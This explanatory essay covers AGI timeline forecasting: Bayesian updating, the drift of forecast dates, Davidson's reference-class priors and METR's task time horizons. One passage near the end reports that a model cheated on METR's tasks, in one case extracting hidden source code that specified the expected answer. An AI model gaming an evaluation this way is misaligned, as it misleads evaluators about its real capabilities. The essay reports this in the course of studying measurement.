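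The rule applies to the average change, and the more likely direction can still be predictable. Clara has a 60% chance of raising her forecast, but a fall would be larger. In a 2023 essay on predictable updating, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper. She is 99% sure that her confidence will rise by one point, and she allows a 1% chance that it will drop to zero. Carlsmith also describes a passenger on a riverboat with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. A waterfall would be deadly one time in ten, so her risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will pass a sign saying so a mile before the spot. She can be 80% sure that she will see no sign and raise her estimate to 10%, even though she thinks she will probably survive. A forecaster can therefore reason well and still make a series of upward revisions.

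Carlsmith explains that people should never give more than a 1/x chance to their probability for an event ever growing x times larger. A forecaster who gave AGI by 2030 a 10% chance in 2020 should have allowed at most a 20% chance of later reaching 50%. If she has now reached 50%, either something fairly unlikely happened or her 10% was too low. We can't tell which from the history of her forecasts alone. That history also gives no reason to think her 50% is too low, because a forecaster who has taken the surprising evidence into account has no reason to expect a further change in either direction.

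### Why a median date can drift anyway

Published timelines give median dates for AGI. They seldom give the probability of AGI by the same year from one forecast to the next, and the rule for those probabilities need not hold for median dates.

Suppose a forecaster always gives AGI a 7% chance of arriving within the next year if it hasn't arrived already. Her median wait is the number of years n for which 0.93ⁿ = 0.5, about 9.6, so at the start of 2027 her median date is mid-2036. If 2027 passes without AGI and she learns nothing else, her median is still 9.6 years away, which is now mid-2037. Her date moves one year later for every year without AGI. By her own estimate, there is a 48% chance that this will happen ten years in a row. Her 7% could have been right throughout, even if critics complained by then that AGI was always ten years away.

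Her probability of AGI by a fixed date should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold a year later, and it does. At the start of 2027 she gives a 51.6% chance to AGI by the end of 2036. A year without AGI, which she considers 93% likely, lowers this to 48.0%, and the arrival of AGI, which she considers 7% likely, raises it to 100%. The weighted average is 51.6%. Her mean date, unlike her median, also has an expected change of zero. The mean waiting time is 1/0.07, or about 14.3 years, so a 93% chance that the date moves one year later offsets a 7% chance that it moves 13.3 years earlier.

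A calibrated median can also have an expected drift towards earlier dates. Suppose AGI will come either in 2030, with a probability of 46%, or in 2070, so that the median is 2070. Next year's news has an 80% chance of raising the probability of 2030 to 52% and a 20% chance of lowering it to 22%, which averages 46% as required. The median will therefore probably move forty years earlier, and otherwise it will stay at 2070. This shift is predictable even though nobody has made a mistake.

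An observer who knows only the published dates therefore can't tell whether forecasters have been updating badly. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin proved a general version of this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019). They showed that for any sequence of expected values, however erratic, there is some possible world in which a perfect reasoner would be likely to produce it. To judge the sequence, an observer also needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was at each step, and most old AGI forecasts give only a single year.

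Still, the constant-hazard case gives some support to people who think the drift implies a still earlier date. When forecasters learn nothing new, their median date moves later as time passes, so those who move it earlier must have raised their hazard by more than enough to offset that shift. A median fifty years away corresponds to a constant hazard of about 1.4% a year, and one five years away to about 13%. If its forecasts assumed a constant hazard, the Metaculus crowd would have raised that hazard ninefold between 2020 and 2024. That is a large change of opinion, and it is reasonable to ask whether it came too slowly.

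### Do groups of forecasters react too slowly?

The most persuasive argument for extrapolating the drift is that real forecasters reason imperfectly. If they typically adjust their dates too little when news arrives, each revision is evidence that another will follow in the same direction.

Economists have a standard test for this, which they owe to Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*. They take many forecasts whose outcomes are known, such as inflation a year ahead, and fit the equation

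outcome − forecast = a + b × (latest revision of the forecast) + noise.

If forecasters use all available information well, b is zero and the revision does not help predict the remaining error. A negative b means that forecasters moved too far. If b is positive, they moved too little, and outcomes tend to lie beyond the revised forecast in the direction of the revision. With b = 0.5, a forecast that has just risen by two points will be one point too low on average. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread evidence of slow adjustment in American and international forecasts.

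A group can react slowly to news even if each member is sensible. Suppose a panel's average date for AGI is 2040 at the start of 2027, news then justifies 2036, and half of the members who haven't yet revised do so each quarter. The average moves to 2038 after one quarter, 2037 after two and mid-2036 after three. Each revision is followed by further revisions that add up to the same size, so b equals 1. An observer who understood this would adjust the first new average from 2038 to 2036, while extending the first quarter's fall in a straight line would give mid-2028. Slow reaction justifies a correction that shrinks as the group catches up, but the crossing formula assumes the fall never slows.

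Economic forecasts provide some evidence of how long forecasters take to catch up with news. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2008), in *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, traced forecast errors after sudden economic shocks and found that half of the error disappeared within about six months to a year. If AGI forecasters were equally slow, at most a sixteenth of their initial error about ChatGPT, released in November 2022, would have remained four years later. The steep falls of 2022 and 2023 would then be of almost no use in predicting the next revision, and only recent news would still be affecting forecasts.

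Individual forecasters may instead overreact to news. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) applied the test to 22 series of professional forecasts of growth, prices, unemployment, housing and interest rates, some of them starting in 1968. They found that b was usually positive for the consensus, or average forecast, but usually negative for individuals. They estimated that a typical forecaster reacted to news about 50% more strongly than a rational one would. Both results can hold because each forecaster has some private information. She overreacts to what she has seen and doesn't react to what only her colleagues have seen, so the average can still move too little.

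Economists haven't settled whether forecasters react too much or too little to news. Fuhrer, in a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, examined individual answers from professional forecasters in the United States and Europe and from American consumers, and found that they also reacted much too weakly to new information. The reaction may depend on how strong the news is. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. If AGI forecasters do the same, they would have revised their forecasts too little after a major advance such as GPT-4 and too much after an ordinary month of benchmark results, and a long history of revisions would contain both errors.

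One finding by Bordalo and colleagues resembles the drift in AGI forecasts more closely than the rest. Consensus forecasts of interest rates were too high on average over their sample, which ended in 2016, probably because rates fell for decades and forecasters adjusted only partly to the trend. Someone who noticed the repeated errors could have improved on the consensus for years by guessing lower. But they could not have worked out from the errors when the decline would end, and American interest rates rose steeply in 2022.

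### Measuring how much beliefs move

Augenblick and Rabin developed a test of whether forecasters update correctly, which can be used without knowing what evidence the forecasters saw. They define the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability. For a forecaster who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

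Their example is the probability that two fair coins both land heads. It starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, so movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty that the two tosses remove.

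Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, these forecasters' beliefs moved about 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. In large betting markets on sports events, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal once the economists had removed very rapid price changes. People who overreact to news or forget their starting point typically move too much, while those who underreact move too little. So the best evidence on people who give probabilities for world events, the group in these studies most like AGI forecasters, suggests that they don't generally move too slowly.

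That doesn't show that AGI forecasters are updating correctly. The test is good at detecting people who swing back and forth, but its inventors acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting a steady drift towards one outcome. It also needs a lot of data, and they recommend it only when the total movement in a data set is at least 3. A forecaster who raises the probability of AGI by 2030 from 10% to 50% in eight steps of five points produces a movement of 0.02, so it would take 150 such histories to reach that minimum. They also prove that a single sequence of very small changes can never show that a forecaster is updating wrongly.

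### Expecting progress without counting it

Carlsmith suggests that people might be slow to update their views on AI in particular because they may predict an advance correctly but not recognize its consequences until they see it. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but trying the new ones still changed how seriously he felt he should take them.

His main example is the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to the next major model being frighteningly capable, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her overall risk estimate should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If she goes only by her present feelings, she might say 10%, then jump to 50% when the model turns out as capable as she expected. Carlsmith believes he made this mistake himself. He once estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance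 that the relevant advanced systems would exist by then. Together these figures imply that he would still be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe once he saw such systems, but on reflection he expected to be much more worried.

Timelines are open to the same error. If a forecaster was almost sure in 2025 that AI would soon do a full day's programming work, and moved her AGI date much earlier when it did, she should have made most of that revision in 2025. But forecasters who wrote that coding progress in early 2026 had exceeded their expectations were right to revise their dates. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of what people expected beforehand.

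Carlsmith tends to trust his future judgement over his present one, because it will rest on more evidence, but he accepts that this depends on the case. Someone with a fear of flying, for example, knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on board, but she shouldn't raise her estimate in advance.

### One event and very few revisions

The economists' regressions work because inflation and interest rates are announced repeatedly. Economists can compare hundreds of forecasts by dozens of people with the outcomes and estimate b from the average. AGI forecasts have no outcome yet, so the left side of the equation is missing for all of them.

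Borrowing b from economics isn't safe. The latest fall in the Metaculus median for general AI, to November 2030, was 2.25 years. If b were 0.5, as it might be for a consensus that updates too slowly, the corrected date would be about September 2029. If b were −0.2, as it might be for forecasters who overreact, it would be about April 2031. Both adjustments are modest, and the available research doesn't settle which direction is right.

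Metaculus forecasts may be slow to update. A public forecast can lag because members who answered long ago haven't returned, to the extent that the published figure still counts their answers. However, the explanation that reconciles the consensus with individual forecasters depends on private information, and AGI forecasters mostly watch the same model releases and read one another's posts. When forecasters share information, a tendency to overreact doesn't cancel out in the average and can spread through the whole group.

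Checking whether each revision predicts the next is another way to look for slow reaction, and it doesn't require known outcomes. Since early 2025, the Metaculus forecast has moved later twice, barely changed, then moved earlier. Successive changes resemble each other, as they would if forecasters adjusted slowly. They would also resemble each other if AI progress had fallen short of forecasters' expectations for most of 2025 and exceeded them for most of 2026. With only one reversal in the record, the two explanations fit equally well, and a rule of following the last revision would have failed at the turning point.

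Counting the surveys doesn't help much more. Four AI Impacts surveys give only three revisions, and if each were equally likely to go in either direction, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. Individual forecasters provide more revisions, but many of them revised in the same months for the same reasons, and some changed what they were forecasting. The client in the builder example can rely on many earlier projects that finished late, but there is no comparable set of AGI forecasts with known outcomes.

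### What past revisions can support

The drift shows only that earlier and later forecasts disagree. Forecasts of 2070 have not been proved wrong, since AGI could still arrive that year. The later forecasts rest on more evidence, so it is reasonable to prefer them, and anyone who does must conclude that the earlier ones gave too little probability to the next decade or two. Forecasts of particular AI achievements are better evidence of such errors when they can be compared with what happened.

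Past errors are a good reason for humility about the speed of AI progress. They may justify moving some probability to earlier years, especially soon after important news and in a group known to update slowly, but they don't justify adding the same correction every year or show when the corrections should stop. A forecaster who has already allowed for her earlier mistakes would count them twice if she shortened her timeline because it had been shrinking.

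A forecaster doesn't need the drift to check whether her forecast already reflects what she expects to learn. Suppose she gives AGI by the end of 2030 a 50% chance. She also gives a 70% chance that AI will reliably complete month-long software projects by the end of 2027. If it does, she would raise her AGI forecast to 70%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 30%. Weighted by their probabilities, those two forecasts average 58%, which is inconsistent with her 50%, so at least one of her numbers must change. She might raise the 50% to 58%, or decide that month-long software projects would tell her less about AGI than she had assumed.

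## Which past technologies and predictions are a fair comparison?

Nobody yet knows whether AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2030, so for now those dates can only be compared with earlier predictions and other technologies. How plausible the dates look depends largely on which comparison is used. Sceptics tend to point to the 1960s, when leading researchers expected human-level AI within a few decades. Their opponents can point to solar power, which became cheap much sooner than energy experts expected.

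### From similar cases to a forecast

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a school textbook on decision-making. Its members estimated that they needed about two more years. Kahneman then asked a colleague how similar teams had fared. The colleague said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years, and thought that this team was slightly weaker than average. The team finished eight years later.

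The colleague's answer contains the three steps of reference-class forecasting. A forecaster chooses a set of similar past cases (the reference class), finds how often or how quickly they succeeded (the base rate), and adjusts for whatever is unusual about the present case. Kahneman called the result the outside view. The team's own estimate was an inside view, which relies on the details of the project. Its members had mostly extrapolated from their progress so far, and the chapters they had already written were probably the easier ones.

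For a textbook, the right class was obvious and someone knew the outcomes. Neither is true of AGI.

### Predictions of human-level AI since 1957

The most familiar comparison is with earlier predictions of human-level AI. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, was convinced in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would reach human level and set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for such a machine to 1994, give or take ten years.

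Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, traced many of these predictions to their original sources. He concluded that the early optimism was real but that later writers often exaggerate it. In his 1960 text, Simon also wrote that people would keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face, so it is unclear whether he meant anything like AGI. The most extreme quotation, in which Minsky promises a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article that misnames Alan Turing as "Ronald", and Minsky denied having said it.

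A 1972 survey is a better guide to what the field believed. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. The majority expected such machines by 2022 and were too early, but the 42% who expected them later have not been proved wrong.

AI researchers have not promised AGI every decade, and the record before the 1990s contains only one large wave of over-optimism about AGI itself. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders.

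In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined a database of 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The most common forecast put it 15 to 25 years away, no matter when the forecast was made. They found no support for the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. Their best-known conclusion was that experts' dates were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

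That conclusion was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to an error in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. AI Impacts says the main clue was that Armstrong and Sotala's public data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. With the error corrected, the study gives no reason to think experts are as uninformed as everyone else, though it doesn't show that they are accurate.

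The sources of the 95 dates are also less varied than they look. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a graph of such predictions came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

Another problem with counting failed predictions is that, until AGI arrives, every prediction whose date has passed must have failed. The record at the end of 2028 will be an unbroken series of failures whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2129. These failures all reflect the same fact, that AGI does not exist yet, so a forecaster should count that fact only once.

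Suppose someone in 1956 thought that AGI had a constant yearly chance of arriving, and a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Under that model, the chance of reaching 2026 without AGI would be 0.5^(70/20), or about 9%. Seventy years without AGI are therefore a good reason to doubt the model, though they don't refute it.

### Fusion, driverless cars, radiologists and solar panels

Other technologies offer a more varied comparison because some of them have arrived. Fusion power is the standard example of one that hasn't. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Seventy-one years later, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. Funding is part of the reason. Under a 1976 US government plan, the date of a working reactor depended on the budget, and below a certain level of spending one might never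 be built. Spending later fell below that level. Funding for AI companies has risen instead, so comparisons with fusion should account for this difference.

Driverless cars were late by a smaller margin. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and Tesla missed that date. But Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in 2020, and by 2025 it was providing hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several American cities. The delay was about three years if the target was a driverless taxi in one suitable city, but no car can yet drive anywhere a person can.

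In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, many hospitals struggle to find enough radiologists. Hinton has since told The New York Times that he was speaking only about image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Besides reading scans, radiologists consult other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses. The case therefore gives more reason to doubt forecasts about jobs than forecasts about what AI can do.

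Solar power is the best-documented case of the opposite error, in which forecasts underestimate progress. Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer (2022), in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how quickly the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but the cost fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projection implied a fall of 23% and the fastest implied less than 50%, while the actual fall was about 80%.

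Energy modellers also underestimated the deployment of solar power. Way and his co-authors trace these errors partly to the models' assumptions, such as a minimum cost for solar power and a maximum rate at which it could spread. Actual costs and growth repeatedly passed these limits. The modellers had decades of data showing a steady decline in cost, and they would have made better forecasts by extending that trend.

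People who expect AGI soon see a similar pattern in AI. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, for example, the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. But solar power is a famous example because it succeeded. Coal, oil and gas cost roughly as much today, after inflation, as they did more than a century ago, so a forecaster who expected them to fall in price like solar panels would have been badly wrong. Solar forecasts were also easier to check than AGI forecasts, because the prediction and the outcome were both in dollars, and there is no agreed unit for the distance to AGI.

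### A starting probability from several classes

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to combine several comparisons instead of choosing one. He asks what someone should believe about AGI if they knew only how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort had gone into it, and that nobody had succeeded. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

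He begins with Laplace's rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose each year of research has the same unknown chance p of producing AGI, and every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Its average over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). The average chance of n failures followed by a success is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance of success next year, after n failures:

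1/(n + 2).

The rule works as if researchers had already seen one success and one failure before they started, so it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, when n is 0. By this rule, the scientists who founded the field at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Those odds are unreasonably high for an ambitious research project.

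Davidson therefore lets the user choose the number of imaginary successes, v, and imaginary failures, w. The chance of success in the first year is v/(v + w), and after n real failures it is v/(v + w + n). If the first-year chance is 1/N, then v + w = vN, and dividing top and bottom by v gives

1/(N + n/v).

The smaller v is, the faster the estimate falls as failures accumulate. Davidson mostly uses v = 1, which makes the chance of success in the next year 1/(N + n). The chance of success within the next m years is then m/(N + n + m − 1), because most terms cancel when the yearly chances of failure are multiplied together.

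His central choice for the first-year chance is 1/300. By the end of 2026, researchers will have failed for 70 years, so the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/370, or 0.27%. For the four years from 2027 to 2030 it is 4/373, or 1.1%, and for the ten years to the end of 2036 it is 2.6%. The cumulative chance from 2027 would reach 50% after 369 years, in 2395.

The result is low mainly because the first-year chance was low, and the long record of failure lowers it only a little. Someone who started with 1/300 in 1956 would have given AGI only a 19% chance of arriving by 2026, so its absence is not very surprising and reduces the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. Davidson based the first-year chance on four reference classes, and the last column of the table shows the result of the formula for each of his figures.

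| Reference class | Reasoning | First-year chance | AGI in 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build, cautious estimate | 25% succeed within 100 years | 1/300 | 1.1% |
| The same class, optimistic estimate | 50% succeed within 50 years | 1/50 | 3.3% |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten attempts, with fewer than 0.5 successes expected in ten years | Below 1/100 | Below 2.3% |
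| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 | Below 2.0% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 unsolved conjectures falls each year | 1/170 | 1.6% |

Davidson considers the ambitious technologies the most informative class and the conjectures the least informative, although the conjectures have the best data. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

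### Counting effort instead of years

AI research in 1960 involved a few dozen people and very slow computers, so if progress depends on effort, recent years should count for more. Davidson therefore also ran the model counting each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research as one attempt, and again counting each 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run as one.

For research, he took 4.3% a year as normal growth, the rate at which the American research workforce grew between 1930 and 2014. He estimated from the number of published papers that AI research grows 11% a year. At that rate, each calendar year contains about two and a half times as many 1% increases as a normal year, so seventy years of AI research count as about 174 normal years and the next four count as about ten. The chance of AGI in 2027–2030 becomes 10/(300 + 174 + 10 − 1), or 2.1%, almost twice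 the result from counting calendar years.

To count computing power alongside human research, Davidson had to convert one into the other. He used an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, which found that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given result 44-fold in seven years. Total AI research had roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power. On that basis, one doubling of computing power counts for about 3.3 normal years.

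On his assumptions, the largest training run grew by a factor of almost 10¹⁸ between 1956 and 2020, or about 59 doublings. If it grew a thousandfold between 2020 and 2026 and grows another hundredfold by the end of 2030, the doublings up to 2026 count as about 227 normal years of failed attempts, and those still to come count as 22 more years of attempts. The chance of AGI in 2027–2030 is then about 4%, nearly four times as high as in the calendar version.

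Davidson's own results, calculated from the end of 2020, put the three methods in the same order. His central chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% counting years, 8% counting research and 15% counting computing power. For the last figure, he also gave some weight to a later starting date, on the argument that nobody could have built AGI before computers approached the power of a brain, so earlier failures are uninformative. With a high first-year chance and a start in 2000, he got as much as 28%. After combining the versions and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he settled on 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

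Some of his inputs are already out of date. His cautious projection was that companies would spend $100 million on the largest training run by 2036, but Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. Faster spending means more attempts in the next few years, but also that more attempts have already failed. If spending levels off, the yearly chance of AGI drops, which is one way to justify a forecast in which that chance falls after 2030.

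One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* argued that the method was useless because there was no clear "first trial" at building AGI, let alone a sensible probability for it. The model does unrealistically make AGI more likely in 1957 than in any later year. Davidson tested versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, so that the chance starts near zero and rises. When he kept the chance of success within the first 100 years the same, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to between 5% and 7%. The unrealistic early years therefore matter less than the commenter implied, but choosing the first-year probability still requires judgement.

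Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, lists a more serious limitation in its explanation of the model, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022). The model does not account for how capable current systems are. In 2021 that was a reason to think its near-term probabilities were too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI. In 2026 many forecasters would raise those probabilities instead.

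### The reference-class problem

A 60-year-old man who cycles every day and smokes can be grouped with cyclists, smokers or 60-year-old men. Each group has a different death rate, and the statistics don't show which rate is right for him. An insurer can narrow the group to 60-year-old cyclists who smoke, but each added condition leaves fewer people from whom to estimate the rate. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

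No past technology has matched people at nearly all cognitive work, so any class of past technologies we compare with AGI leaves out something important. Someone who calls AGI "another fusion" has assumed that the remaining obstacles are large and poorly understood, while someone who prefers "another solar panel" has assumed that steady improvement leads all the way to the goal. Both have assumed their conclusion by choosing the comparison, so the historical figures add little support.

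Even a single reference class can give very different answers. The 11 ambitious technologies on Davidson's list took a median of 75 years to complete. Counting 75 years from 1956 gives 2031, close to the dates that many forecasters now favour. But the list contains only projects that succeeded. Davidson's cautious estimate tries to correct for the missing projects, and this moves the date from 2031 to a median of 2395.

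People also choose reference classes after they know how things turned out. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews admits he once thought it a bad bet to build a career on AI becoming enormously important. He doubted people such as Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and now thinks their bet succeeded beyond anything he had imagined. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that AI enthusiasts are always wrong. But people who made similar bets on technologies that failed are harder to remember, and being right about AI's importance is different from being right about when AGI will arrive.

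Applying the same reasoning to other technologies is a useful check. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's introduction to his work, pointed out that the prior should work equally well for mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality or medicine that extends life faster than people age. If a method predicts that several of these will arrive within a decade, its probability estimates are likely too high. Davidson had included the class of technologies under development in 2020 for this reason.

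Using several reference classes, and choosing their weights before calculating the results, also makes it harder to pick the class that gives a preferred answer. Someone still has to decide which classes to include, so this doesn't remove the problem entirely.

### When should specific evidence outweigh the base rate?

Sceptics can also point to failed predictions about technologies other than AI. People have often claimed that some technology would soon transform most of human life, and such claims have usually been wrong or decades early. If one in twenty came true on time, a new claim should start with a 5% probability, however impressive its supporters find the evidence. Few people would put the actual rate near 50%, but the exact figure is unknown. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed old forecasts of ten years or more and found that many were too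 vague to score.

The reply is that a base rate is for people who know nothing else about the case. A doctor starts with how common a disease is, then gives more weight to the patient's test results. Forecasters now have a lot of specific evidence about AI, while Simon had nothing comparable in 1957. Sarma and colleagues single out trends in computing power, the large sums that informed investors have committed and the regular improvement of models with scale as evidence with real predictive value.

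A 4% chance of AGI by 2030, the estimate from counting computing power, corresponds to odds of 1 to 24. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster who starts there and wants to reach even odds needs evidence that is 24 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't. If she starts from the 1.1% that comes from counting years, the evidence must be 92 times as likely. She can combine weaker pieces of evidence by multiplying these ratios if the pieces are independent, so two with a ratio of 5 give 25. But growth in computing power is already part of the 4%, so she can't count it again, and many of the other signs depend on one another, so their ratios can't simply be multiplied.

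The early researchers thought they had specific evidence too. In 1967 Minsky could list machines that learned to play games and handled abstract mathematics and sentences in ordinary language. Muehlhauser quotes a history of the field in which the computer scientist Danny Hillis describes visiting the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1974 and finding it in a state of "explosive growth". When Hillis joined the laboratory a few years later, the problems looked harder, and methods that had worked in simple demonstrations failed on larger tasks. Those demonstrations were real achievements, but they were almost as likely to happen if AGI was a century away as if it was close.

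Present systems pass a much harder test, because people use them for paid work that nobody simplified for the machine. Today's evidence is therefore stronger than Minsky's, and a probability well above the base rate is reasonable. How far above depends on how often AI this useful would appear without AGI following within four years, and there is no earlier case from which to estimate that.

The starting probability therefore still matters. Suppose two forecasters agree that the specific evidence is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2030. The one who started at 4% ends at 29%, and the one who started at 1.1% ends at 10%. To reach 50%, the first would need evidence about two and a half times as strong, and the second would need evidence nine times as strong. Their forecasts could differ by a factor of three even if they agreed on every fact about present-day AI.

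## How does extrapolating AI progress lead to 2028 to 2030?

Much of the specific evidence for an early date comes from one measurement, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled every few months since 2019. By assuming that the doubling will continue, forecasters can calculate when AI will complete tasks that take a person a month or a year. Commonly used doubling times give dates between 2028 and 2030 for a year's work, but other defensible targets and success rates give dates from 2027 to 2034.

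### From timed tasks to a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR makes this measurement. METR assembled 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours, and the longest task takes 30. Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts at the tasks. The length of a task is the average time of the people who succeeded, calculated as a geometric mean to limit the influence of very slow attempts. Where METR had no usable timing, a researcher estimated the length.

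Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR summarises this decline by fitting a logistic curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

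For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. A curve through 16 and 3.1 hours has a β of about 0.84. On this curve, the model would succeed at 91% of one-hour tasks and 12% of tasks that take a person 167 hours, or one month of work. Horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes.

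Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release date for the leading models and fits a straight line. A straight line on this plot means that the horizon always takes the same time to double.

### The current series

METR (2026) enlarged its test suite in January 2026 to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. The next table gives selected horizons from that suite, with a newer figure for GPT-6 Astra.

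| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
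| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | – |

The intervals widen because the latest models succeed at most of the tasks, so few are hard enough to tell the models apart. Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that researchers have usually guessed rather than measured how long the longest tasks take people. In January, METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 long tasks. METR warns that its January suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

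Cheating also affects measured time horizons. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that specified the expected answer. Its measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts.

The estimated doubling time is shorter for trends that start later. Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240) from their original data, which ran from 2019 to early 2025. With the enlarged task suite, METR estimated 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

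Part of that acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 is 165 days on the old suite of tasks and 131 days on the new one. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

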